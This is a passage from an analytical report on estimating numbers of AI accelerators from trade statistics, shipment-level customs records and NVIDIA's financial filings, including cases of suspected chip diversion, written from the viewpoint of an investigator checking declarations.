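Even the Banamex figures imply different totals for US server imports. Taiwan's $72.2 billion is supposedly 36% of the total, which implies $201 billion, while Mexico's $60.4 billion is supposedly 34.5%, which implies $175 billion. The ranking of the two countries is fairly secure. Marginal Revolution's *Mexico (Taiwan) fact of the day* (2026), which quotes the *Financial Times*, also puts Taiwan narrowly ahead for the year and Mexico ahead in May. But an investigator cannot infer anything about missing chips from a difference as small as $10 billion between two such estimates.

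### Comparing the exporter's figures with the importer's

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's data and an import in the other's. Comparing the two is called mirror statistics, and tax authorities have long used it to look for smuggling and false invoices. The same comparison can be used to check accelerator shipments against data that neither government controls alone.

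Taiwanese and US figures for Taiwan's exports to the United States in 2025 differ by only 1.6%. Taiwan recorded $198.2 billion of exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China*, and the United States recorded $201.4 billion of imports, according to Chinascope. Differences in timing and origin are more likely to explain the gap than freight and insurance costs. Most countries include those costs in the value of imports but not exports, whereas the main US import series leaves them out.

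The agreement is much weaker for individual codes. The monthly data from the Federal Reserve add up to the following totals for 2024, in billions of dollars:

| Code | Goods | Taiwan's exports to the US | US imports from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units, including servers | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | 31.8 | 6.7 |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | 6.8 | 25.0 |
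| All three | | 54.5 | 47.6 |

Taiwan's export figures and US import figures for servers matched almost exactly. The figures for other hardware differed, and most of the gap seems to come from classification. Taiwanese exporters apparently declared accelerator boards as computer units (8471.80), while American importers declared the same boards as parts. The legal boundary between the two codes is also unclear. An analyst who compared only 8471.80 would see $25 billion more hardware leaving Taiwan than arriving in the United States.

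Combining the codes reduces the gap to $6.9 billion, or about 13% of Taiwan's figure. Timing accounts for some of the monthly differences. In April 2024 Taiwan reported $5.9 billion and the United States $3.7 billion, but in October the United States reported more, $4.6 billion to Taiwan's $3.7 billion. But delays of a few days should mostly cancel out over a year, so the annual gap probably has other causes, such as goods that Taiwanese exporters declared for the United States but sent through a third country.

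The two countries' figures for servers stopped matching in 2025. De Soyres and colleagues point out that in July both countries reported about $13 billion for the three codes together. The United States put $8.9 billion of this under 8471.50, but Taiwan put only $3.9 billion there. This may be because NVIDIA's newer boards combine GPUs with a CPU, so an importer can reasonably call them processing units. Comparing the two countries' server figures worked well in 2024 but would have given a false alarm a year later.

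Mirror statistics cannot detect the most common kind of diversion. If a Malaysian company legally imports servers from Taiwan and someone later smuggles them into China, Taiwan's export figures and Malaysia's import figures will match, and the smuggled servers will appear in neither Malaysia's exports nor China's imports. A mismatch is more likely when goods never enter the declared country. For example, Taiwan might report exporting $500 million of servers to a country that records importing only $300 million. That gap would be a reason to request the individual customs entries, but would not by itself be evidence of a crime.

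### Taiwan in UN data, trade zones and hidden figures

The easiest place to compare many countries is UN Comtrade, the United Nations' free database of trade statistics. It has no entry named Taiwan, because the UN regards Taiwan as part of China. Taiwan's trade appears under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified" (country code 490). This category can also include trade with Asian partners that the reporting country did not identify, but in practice nearly all of it is Taiwan's.

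UN Comtrade lists Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", so an investigator who looks for Taiwan by name could miss the largest exporter of AI servers. Comtrade's figures for China exclude Taiwan. Its product codes also stop at six digits. Taiwan's own customs statistics use longer codes and are published sooner, so they are the better source for its exports.

Free-trade zones create another source of error. The United States publishes two import series that treat these zones differently:

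- General imports include goods when they arrive, even if they go into a zone or a bonded warehouse.
- Imports for consumption include goods only when they are released to the US market.

US general imports include H200s that stay in a bonded warehouse on their way to China, but imports for consumption do not. Estimating additions to the American stock from either series requires subtracting re-exports, which US statistics list separately from exports of domestic goods. Many other countries publish only one import series, and goods that only change ships or planes in a port such as Singapore's usually do not appear in that country's trade statistics.

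Statistical agencies withhold some trade figures because, when only one or two companies import a product, a published total could reveal their business to competitors. The US Census Bureau does this if a company asks and the bureau agrees that the figure exposes confidential information. It then moves the value into a broader category so that the national total remains correct. Accelerators are likely candidates for suppression in small countries, where a single cloud company may account for nearly all the servers imported in a month.

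### Turning dollars into chips

To estimate the number of chips behind a trade figure, such as the $165 billion of US server imports in 2025, an investigator has to divide the value by a price per chip. Instrumental's price for a 72-GPU rack works out to about $42,000 to $56,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack. Tom's Hardware gives about $50,000 for a B200 or B300 alone. Older chips cost less. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen, an H100 comes to $31,250. A range of $31,250 to $55,556 therefore covers most NVIDIA hardware of that year, although the low end excludes the rest of the server.

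The share of the imports that contained accelerators is also unknown. Ordinary web servers and gaming PCs have the same tariff code, so suppose that accelerator servers made up somewhere between 50% and 90% of the value. The lowest and highest estimates are then:

$165 billion × 0.5 ÷ $55,556 ≈ 1.5 million chips

$165 billion × 0.9 ÷ $31,250 ≈ 4.8 million chips

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, and chips that cloud companies design for themselves could widen the gap. Google pays a manufacturer to make its TPUs, so their customs value may be close to the cost of production, without the profit that NVIDIA adds. Suppose a fifth of the $165 billion was for such chips, at an invented $10,000 each. That alone would be 3.3 million chips. If another 70% of the imports was for NVIDIA hardware at the lowest price, the total would rise to about 7 million:

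$33 billion ÷ $10,000 = 3.3 million

$115.5 billion ÷ $31,250 ≈ 3.7 million

A range of 1.5 million to 7 million is too wide to reveal even ten hidden data centres. The largest source of uncertainty is the mix of products. Even an investigator who knew every price would have to guess how much of the trade was in NVIDIA racks, in-house chips and ordinary servers.

The quantity field can sometimes narrow the range. Dividing value by quantity gives an average price per item, and an average of $3.5 million for one country and month almost certainly means full racks. But averages for mixed goods are misleading. One such rack and 6,999 gaming PCs at $1,000 each would average about $1,500 an item, which would give no sign of the rack's 72 accelerators. Small, specialised flows are therefore the easiest to convert into accelerator counts, while the totals for the United States are among the hardest.

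Trade data omit chips that never cross a border. Huawei accelerators made and installed in China leave no trade record, and neither do NVIDIA chips that go straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Taiwanese data centre. Chips in servers assembled in the United States usually still appear in the data, because the boards inside those servers are imported. That will change as TSMC's factories in Arizona grow, since a processor made, packaged and installed in the United States would not appear in any country's customs data. CSIS expects US chipmaking capacity to triple between 2022 and 2032.

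### Records of single shipments

Shipment-level records can avoid much of the guesswork about prices because they may name the product. Three kinds matter for accelerators.

A shipping line issues a bill of lading for goods it has agreed to carry. The bill usually lists the shipper, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the ports, the number of packages, the weight and a short description, but often no price. An air waybill is the equivalent for air freight. When a forwarder combines several customers' goods into one load, it issues a separate "house" waybill for each customer, while the airline's "master" waybill may name only the forwarder at each end. Customs filings normally add the tariff code, value and quantity.

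US law makes the cargo lists of arriving ships public, and companies including Panjiva, ImportGenius and Descartes Datamyne clean the data and sell access to it. Importers and shippers can ask customs to withhold their names for renewable two-year periods. The vendors also sell customs filings from other countries, including India, Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Mexico and several South American states. Filings from some of these countries omit the buyer's name, the seller's name or both. Taiwan, Japan and most of the European Union do not release filings by company.

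US ship data are the wrong records for tracing AI servers, because high-value electronics from Taiwan mostly travel by air and racks from Mexico come by land. *Tariff Fears Overtaken By High-Flying Optimism In U.S. Imports* describes computer servers as air cargo. An economist quoted by Mexico News Daily said that one trailer of servers can be worth as much as a thousand cars. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that US customs does not have to release aircraft cargo lists, and cargo lists for lorries are not public either.

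The Journal of Commerce's *2026 Top 100 Importers & Exporters* (2026) shows the gap. It charts US electronics imports by container volume, using the shipping database PIERS, and lists China, Vietnam, South Korea, Thailand and India as origins. It does not list Taiwan or Mexico, which supply most American AI servers.

| Route | Usual transport | Can an outsider buy a record that names the companies? |
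|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to the US | Air | Generally no |
| Mexico to the US | Lorry | Not from the US side; Mexican filings are on sale, with varying detail |
| Taiwan to Vietnam or Indonesia | Air | Often, from the importing country |
| Malaysia to India | Air or sea | Often, from Indian filings |

Commercial databases of shipment records have their best coverage in countries that many diverted chips pass through and their worst on the routes that carry most of the legal trade. They are therefore quite useful for investigating a particular buyer, but poor for counting accelerators worldwide.

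### Servers from India and the case of Megaspeed

In October 2024 Bloomberg used Indian customs records to trace AI servers to Russia. Between April and August of that year, Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, sent Russian trading companies 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers with a total declared value of about $300 million. The records also indicated that servers of this model had reached India from Malaysia.

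Because the filings named the model, the conversion into chips was far more precise than it could be with national totals. An XE9680 holds eight accelerators:

1,111 × 8 = 8,888 accelerators

The price gives a useful check on that number:

$300 million ÷ 8,888 ≈ $33,750 for each accelerator and its share of the server

That price is about right for the H100 generation. A price of $3,000 would have suggested empty servers or a false description. The filings still left some uncertainty about which chips the servers contained, since Dell sells the XE9680 with accelerators from more than one manufacturer. They also contained no serial numbers, so an inspector who later found such a server in Moscow could not have used the filings to prove it was one of the 1,111.

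The Indian case stood out because a drug company was selling goods that didn't match its business. In the second case, the purchases looked normal for the buyer, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed became one of NVIDIA's largest customers in Southeast Asia, and US officials investigated whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. In late 2025, Bloomberg reviewed customs records and found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs.

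These figures average about $33,800 per GPU. That is low for a total that included many of the newer Blackwell chips, but both numbers are minimums and may not cover the same shipments, so the average is not a reliable price. The records were good evidence of what Megaspeed had bought, but they could not show whether the chips were still in its data centres or who was using them. NVIDIA said it had found no sign of diversion. To test that, someone would have to count the GPUs at the sites and compare the total with the 136,000.

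Tracing accelerators through shipment-level customs data depends on how carefully the goods were described. An investigator can infer eight accelerators from "Dell PowerEdge XE9680", but not from "computer equipment" under the same tariff code. Smugglers can choose the vaguer description, and so can honest companies that don't want competitors to know what they ship. Finding no matching records is therefore weak evidence that a company has no accelerators.

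### How long the data last

Published trade statistics are among the most durable records of accelerator shipments. Governments rarely delete them, and the older series began well before the first AI chip. The customs entries used to compile them can disappear much sooner.

| Data | How far back or for how long |
|---|---|
| US monthly trade by ten-digit code | From 1989 |
| UN Comtrade | Annual data from 1962, monthly from 2010 |
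| Commercial copies of US ship cargo lists | From the mid-2000s, depending on the vendor |
| A US importer's own entry documents | Five years from the date of entry |
| An EU importer's own documents | At least three years |

American importers may therefore begin to discard entry documents for the first H100s around the time exporters' records of those chips expire. After that, the monthly totals will still show the dollar value of goods that arrived under each code, but it may be impossible to trace a line to a particular shipment.

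Commercial databases can outlast the original documents because vendors keep the data they have bought, but their supply of new data is less secure. Since 2022, Indian law has made it a crime to publish the details of individual importers' and exporters' customs declarations without authorisation, though vendors have continued to sell Indian data. Strict enforcement of such a rule could cut off one of the better sources within months. An investigator who expects to need these records for a baseline would benefit from buying copies now.

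## Chipmakers' financial reports

A chipmaker's accounts cover every sale, including chips that never cross a border and so don't appear in customs data, and they usually separate data-centre products from the rest. Companies listed in the United States publish these accounts in a quarterly filing called a 10-Q and a longer annual one called a 10-K. Neither filing has to include the number of chips sold, so an investigator has to work it out from revenue, which is divided by region and by type of customer.

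NVIDIA's filings matter most because it is the largest seller of AI chips. Its fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar year 2024.

### Revenue by region

Until mid-2025 NVIDIA assigned each sale to the country where it sent the bill. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, NVIDIA switched to the country where the customer has its headquarters and recalculated earlier figures to match. Fiscal 2025 therefore exists in two versions, shown here in billions of dollars:

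| Region | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | No separate line |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

The two versions of the table cover the same sales, but China's share of revenue is 13% in the first and 19% in the second. The extra $7.9 billion must have come mostly from companies headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong that were billed elsewhere. The table covers all of NVIDIA's products, including graphics cards for games, and a Chinese company may run its servers in Malaysia, so the increase does not mean that another $7.9 billion of accelerators is in China.

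The Singapore line had caused the most confusion. It reached 22% of revenue in the quarter to July 2025:

$46.7 billion × 0.22 ≈ $10.3 billion

Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S.* that some readers took NVIDIA's high Singapore revenue as a sign of smuggling. NVIDIA said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the goods almost always go elsewhere. The recalculated figures support this explanation. In the same quarter, direct customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for less than $1 billion, so Singaporean companies can have bought at most a tenth of what NVIDIA billed to Singapore.

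NVIDIA added that over 99% of the export-controlled computing products billed to Singapore were for orders from US-based customers. This figure describes who ordered the chips, not where they went, so Zuhair goes too far in concluding that AI chips cannot be going from Singapore to China. A server builder such as Dell is presumably a US-based customer, so the 99% could include servers that someone later diverted. The remaining 1% is small, at most about $100 million for the quarter, or some 2,500 to 4,000 accelerators.

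Neither version gives a shipping address. If Dell's Singapore office pays for accelerators that end up in a Malaysian data centre, the old method puts the sale in Singapore and the new one puts it in the United States. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) gives figures that show how little the new method resembles a map of installed chips. The April column comes from subtracting that quarter from the half-year total, and both are in billions of dollars:

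| Headquarters of direct customer | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.8 | 60.1 |
| Taiwan | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Other | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 81.6 | 96.2 |

Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia together account for 1.3% in the July column, but they probably received a larger share of NVIDIA's products, since buyers there mostly get their chips through American or Taiwanese companies. The Institute for Progress estimates that about a quarter of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States, and China alone is unlikely to hold nearly all of that.

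Reported revenue from Taiwan more than doubled in three months while reported revenue from the United States fell. This was probably because cloud companies elsewhere placed more of their orders through Taiwanese manufacturers, not because of a sudden building boom in Taiwan. For fiscal 2026, NVIDIA estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It did not state a region for the other 24%. Total revenue from Taiwan that year was $42.3 billion, so the revenue with no stated region was at most about $10.2 billion, enough for roughly 250,000 accelerators at $40,000 each.

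Taiwan's line rose again, to $30.3 billion out of $115.8 billion, in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

### What the reports reveal about China

The China line is just as hard to interpret. The H200 was the only accelerator NVIDIA was selling to China under licence in mid-2026, and NVIDIA put those sales at less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the July quarter, or under $0.9 billion. At least $7 billion of the $7.9 billion on the China line must therefore have come from other sales. Gaming products, workstations, cars and robots brought in only $7.2 billion worldwide, so they can't plausibly account for all of the remainder. Some of it probably came from Chinese-headquartered manufacturers that build servers for customers abroad, possibly including Lenovo, which has its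 registered office in Hong Kong.

The remark about the H200 is more useful than the regional table because it concerns one model and one destination. At $25,000 each, $0.9 billion would buy about 36,000 chips, though the actual number was probably lower. NVIDIA said it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed because the Chinese government restricted purchases. The licence files would not show this shortfall.

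Shipments then rose. Second Order by TKN reports $2.4 billion in sales of Hopper data-centre products for China in the October quarter. Hopper is the NVIDIA chip generation that includes the H100 and H200. At prices of $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 to 109,000 chips, still far below the 787,000 or more that the Institute for Progress thought the US cap could allow. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China.

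Financial reports can also be used to estimate how many chips NVIDIA sold to China before those chips needed a licence. Epoch AI records $4.6 billion of H20 sales in spring 2025 and uses a price of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, which gives about 350,000 to 460,000 chips. Analysts estimate that NVIDIA sold around one million H20s in 2024. An H20 is about 15% as fast as an H100, so one million H20s are roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents.

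AMD, NVIDIA's main American competitor, has divided its revenue by billing location, the method NVIDIA gave up. Adding the two companies' China revenue figures would therefore combine two definitions of "China". AMD's data-centre segment includes server processors as well as accelerators. The segment had revenue of $12.6 billion in 2024, of which AMD attributed more than $5 billion to accelerators. An investigator needs the accelerator figure, which came from management's comments rather than the segment table.

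### One company and $5.2 billion

NVIDIA also divides its data-centre revenue by type of customer, and has used two groups since the first quarter of fiscal 2027. NVIDIA defines "Hyperscale" as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The other group, "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", covers data centres that companies and governments build specifically for AI. In the October quarter, Hyperscale brought in $60.1 billion and the other group $47.5 billion.

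The groups depend on how NVIDIA classifies each customer. In the second quarter of fiscal 2027 it moved one company from the second group to Hyperscale because the company had changed its business model, and NVIDIA revised the earlier quarters accordingly. The move shifted $5.2 billion of a single quarter's revenue:

$43.05 billion − $37.87 billion = $5.18 billion

The shift for the quarter before was even larger, at $8.4 billion. It also changed the apparent trend, as the two versions show in billions of dollars:

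| | Hyperscale, first version | Hyperscale, revised | Other group, first version | Other group, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to January 2026 | 33.8 | 42.2 | 28.5 | 20.1 |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 37.4 | 32.2 |
| Growth | 12% | 2% | 31% | 60% |

Hyperscale sales grew at a respectable pace in the first version but barely grew in the revised one. An analyst who combined the April figure from one version with the July figure from the other would get a meaningless growth rate.

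If NVIDIA moved only that one company in the revision, as it reported, the difference between the two versions is its revenue in each quarter from the company, which it did not name. The differences total $29.5 billion over the nine quarters to April 2026, enough for roughly 600,000 to 800,000 accelerators after allowing for networking equipment. The quarterly amounts ranged from $0.2 billion to $8.4 billion, so the company evidently bought in large batches.

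US accounting rules give a similar view of the biggest buyers. A company has to disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, though it may leave out the name. Three direct customers provided 44% of NVIDIA's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027:

16% + 15% + 13% = 44%

An investigator would have to approach only a few companies to account for nearly half of NVIDIA's sales. Those companies may be manufacturers that assemble servers for others, so their shares of NVIDIA's sales do not show who owns the chips.

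Reports occasionally name a site. In August 2026 NVIDIA guaranteed leases at a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, which is to house its hardware for OpenAI. NVIDIA had to describe the deal to investors because it could owe up to $105 billion. The report gives the county, the landlord, the tenant and the planned capacity of about 4.25 gigawatts. NVIDIA expects the first of the campus's nine data centres to start operating in fiscal 2029, so for now this information is more useful for planning inspections than for counting chips.

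### How Epoch AI turns revenue into chips

The most widely used estimate of chip sales comes from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of how many accelerators each large designer has sold, by model and quarter. For NVIDIA the calculation starts with revenue:

chips = compute revenue × hardware share × share of the model ÷ price per chip

The first term excludes networking, the cables and switches that connect the chips. In fiscal 2026, compute made up $162.4 billion, or 84%, of NVIDIA's $193.7 billion in data-centre revenue. A little of the compute revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of it.

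Next, Epoch AI divides the hardware revenue among chip models. NVIDIA does not publish a regular breakdown, but its managers often describe the mix when they present results. For instance, they said that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. In the next quarter, it made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue.

The last step is to divide by price. NVIDIA rarely publishes prices, and large customers negotiate their own, so Epoch AI gathers press reports and analysts' estimates and sets a range for each model:

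| Chip | Period | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H800 (for China) | Until October 2023 | $25,000–35,000 |
| H20 (for China) | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 (for China) | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200, in GB200 systems | From late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
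| B300, in GB300 systems | From mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The $11 billion of early Blackwell sales can serve as an example. If it was all for GB200 hardware, it bought between 262,000 and 333,000 chips:

$11 billion ÷ $42,000 ≈ 262,000

$11 billion ÷ $33,000 ≈ 333,000

A complete rack costs more than this, at $42,000 to $56,000 per GPU, because it also includes networking equipment and parts from other companies. NVIDIA reports networking revenue separately, and its revenue excludes the other companies' parts if a server builder supplies them. Using the rack price here would therefore underestimate the number of chips.

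### Where the price ranges come from

The B200 range combines several kinds of evidence. NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI also estimated that the chip costs about $6,400 to make. If NVIDIA keeps 75% to 80% of the price as gross margin, the production cost is the remaining 20% to 25%:

$6,400 ÷ 0.25 = $25,600

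$6,400 ÷ 0.20 = $32,000

Rack prices give a third estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis put a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or about $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Networking was 18% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter that Epoch AI examined, and subtracting that share leaves roughly $36,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled". The wider range is still safer, since the bank HSBC estimated a rack price of only $2.6 million.

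Much of the price difference between related models comes from memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the extra 61 gigabytes cost NVIDIA about $1,000. To keep a 75% margin, NVIDIA has to raise the selling price by four times that cost, or about $4,000. By the same calculation, the roughly 100 gigabytes that a B300 has beyond a B200 add about $6,000 to its price.

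Complete servers are a further complication, because an eight-GPU H100 server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone. If NVIDIA had sold all its chips in its own servers, the price per chip in its accounts would be much too high. But one 2023 estimate put such servers at only 20% of its data-centre revenue. The other components would then have been about 5.5% of the total:

20% × (0.38 ÷ 1.38) ≈ 5.5%

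Epoch AI does not model this separately and assumes its price ranges are wide enough to cover it. That seems reasonable for a company-wide total, but it would be a poor assumption for a single customer that bought only complete NVIDIA systems.

### Checking the method against Hopper sales

In late 2025 Huang gave outsiders a rare chance to test these prices. He said that NVIDIA had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, excluding China. That works out to:

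$100 billion ÷ 4 million = $25,000 each

Both numbers are round, so the average is only approximate. If revenue was between $95 billion and $105 billion, and the number of chips was between 3.5 million and 4.5 million, the average price per chip could have been anywhere from about $21,000 to $30,000.

Epoch AI's own calculation points to the upper part of that range. It attributes about $126 billion of compute revenue to these Hopper chips, and the number of chips then depends heavily on the price:

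$126 billion ÷ $25,000 ≈ 5 million

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million

Epoch AI considers a price near $30,000 more likely, because Huang is unlikely to have described 5 million chips as 4 million. Besides rounding, it lists several reasons why its revenue figure might be $26 billion higher than Huang's. Some of the money may have paid for server parts, software, or A100 or Blackwell chips. Some may also have come from the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU that the model counts as zero. One analyst had forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023, so the L40 alone can't account for the gap.

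Changing the assumed price by $5,000 therefore changes the estimate by more than 800,000 chips, far more than any one data centre holds. The method can estimate a company's total sales, but it is too imprecise to show that a particular large cluster is missing from a national declaration.

### Two dies in each Blackwell chip

NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, but he was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so NVIDIA had shipped 3 million chips in the usual sense. A reader who added 6 million to the 4 million Hopper chips, which have one die each, would get 10 million instead of 7 million, an overcount of 43%.

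The inspector's count also depends on whether the unit is the GPU or the die. A rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs contains 144 dies, so a declaration that counts GPUs would not match an inventory that counts dies.

With both generations in the same unit, the company's figures and Epoch AI's model compare as follows, in millions of chips sold outside China:

| | NVIDIA | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
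| Hopper | 4.0 | 4.3 | +7.5% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 | 2.54 | −15% |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.84 | −2% |

The totals are close because the two errors nearly cancel out. Comparing computing power is a stricter test, because a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Converted at that ratio, NVIDIA's figures come to about 10.9 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's to about 10.1 million, a gap of 7%.

The Blackwell gap is too large to come from rounding, since Epoch AI's 2.54 million chips would contain about 5.1 million dies, well short of 6 million. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, although NVIDIA's comments on the split were fairly specific. Its Blackwell price may also be too high, because it assumes customers bought the chips in GB200 and GB300 systems, and separate B200 and B300 chips cost slightly less. Epoch AI has left the difference unresolved and says it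 aims for the best overall model of NVIDIA's sales.

The comparison is encouraging but not fully independent, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement. Some agreement on Hopper was therefore expected. The Blackwell comparison better indicates how far off the model might be for a new generation.

### Bringing the count up to date

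Epoch AI last updated its data files on 24 November 2026. The same method gives a rough figure for what NVIDIA has sold since Huang's statement. Data-centre revenue for the four quarters to October 2026 was:

$62.3 billion + $75.2 billion + $89.0 billion + $107.6 billion ≈ $334 billion

With the fiscal 2026 compute share of 84%, and 97% of that for hardware, about $272 billion was for accelerators and the equipment sold with them. The B300 price range then gives between 5.6 million and 7.2 million chips:

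$272 billion ÷ $49,000 ≈ 5.6 million

$272 billion ÷ $38,000 ≈ 7.2 million

NVIDIA has therefore sold about as many chips in the past year as the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had sold in all the years before. The combined total is roughly 12.6 million to 14.2 million, about two-thirds of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted using Epoch AI's figures, though their total probably refers to an earlier date.

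This estimate is less certain than the one for 2025. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, began shipping in the October quarter, and its prices may differ. NVIDIA has also stopped separating compute from networking in its table of revenue by market, and the calculation starts from that split. Networking's share varied between 11% and 18% over the past three fiscal years. Using one end of that range instead of the other would change the result by about half a million chips.

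The date of a count also matters more as sales grow. NVIDIA expects revenue of $130 billion for the 14 weeks to the end of January 2027. If data centres provide the usual 93% of that, the company will sell about 160,000 accelerators a week. A baseline dated 31 December would fall partway through that quarter. Epoch AI handles such dates by assuming constant sales within each reporting period, which dates some chips slightly too early when sales are rising.

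Chipmakers can also record a sale before the chips are installed. NVIDIA can book revenue when a manufacturer in Taiwan takes delivery, and the finished rack may not run until months later. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are running. It does not subtract retired chips, because recent sales make up most of the stock.

### Chips that their designers keep

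Google, unlike NVIDIA, reports no revenue for the accelerators it designs and keeps, so the best financial evidence comes from its supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, orders their production from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI chip revenue comes from Google and divides it by a price per TPU, which it gets by adding Broadcom's margin to the estimated cost of production. Each of these steps is an estimate, whereas the calculation for NVIDIA's chips starts from revenue that NVIDIA itself reports.

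The sources for other designers vary more. Amazon once disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had made, and Epoch AI supplements that number with information about large data centres that use the chips. Cambricon, a listed Chinese designer, reports how many units it made and sold across all its products. Huawei is not listed, so its numbers come from outside analysts.

Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals where it can, and most run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. It is most confident in its figures for NVIDIA and least confident in those for Amazon. The H100-equivalents in the database are based on each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, while the draft treaty uses 16-bit numbers. For most chips, the ratio to the H100 is the same either way.

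The database records sales by designer and model. Identifying the chips' owners requires further evidence, including large cloud companies' reported capital spending.

### A late filing and a question about controls

NVIDIA usually files its quarterly report, the 10-Q, on the day it announces its results. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company announced its October-quarter results on 17 November 2026 but missed the 4 December filing deadline. NVIDIA had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant accounting error could go unnoticed. It planned to file within a five-day extension.

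The weaknesses emerged during a board investigation into Huang, who has since resigned, and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose large GPU imports had already attracted US officials' attention. The investigation also covers possible breaches of export controls. According to Second Order by TKN, NVIDIA withdrew its earlier assurances about its controls for fiscal 2026 and the next two quarters, but said the weaknesses had caused no misstatement of past accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has also opened an inquiry, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* describes as at an early stage.

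An error in NVIDIA's reported revenue would matter less for a count of chips than for investors, because even a 5% error would be small compared with the uncertainty about prices. NVIDIA is also re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan for compliance with US rules, which is more relevant here. The accounts don't distinguish revenue from diverted chips from other chip revenue, so the totals could be entirely correct even if some of the hardware is in the wrong country.

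### How long the figures last

Chipmakers' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission are public and permanent. Exporters may start to discard their oldest H100 invoices in late 2027, but anyone will still be able to read NVIDIA's report for the quarter in which it sold those chips. NVIDIA also cannot secretly change an old filing.

The reports, however, contain only the detail that the company chose or had to publish at the time. In its 2026 annual report, NVIDIA recalculated regional revenue by headquarters only as far back as fiscal 2024. Most A100 sales and the first H100 sales came earlier and remain on the billing basis. The two customer groups go back only to fiscal 2025, so there is no comparable hyperscale figure for 2023, when the H100 became the standard chip for training large models. NVIDIA presumably still has the invoices needed to calculate one, but it is not required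 to do so.

Some of the best details are also outside the permanent record. The two tables that show the reclassified company's purchases are documents on NVIDIA's investor website, and NVIDIA can replace them at any time. The 10-Q filings preserve this information for only some of the same quarters. Huang gave the figures for Hopper and Blackwell in public remarks, and NVIDIA has no obligation to provide similar figures for Rubin.

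## What cloud providers and data-centre operators disclose

A chipmaker's accounts can show roughly how many accelerators it sold, but data-centre operators know which buildings the chips are in. Operators publish some of this information for investors, customers and local authorities. None of those readers needs an inventory of chips, so most of these records lack at least one of the four facts a baseline requires: chip model, number, site and date.

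### Five kinds of public record

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out accelerators, reported in its March 2025 IPO prospectus that it had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres at the end of 2024. That averages about 7,800 GPUs per site, but the prospectus did not break down the total by site. Such a direct count is unusual, and larger companies tend to tell investors less. Microsoft, for example, said in 2025 that it had more than 400 data centres, but not how many accelerators were in them.

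Every publicly listed operator also reports its capital spending, the money it puts into long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. These totals don't show which chip models the operator bought, how many, or where it installed them.

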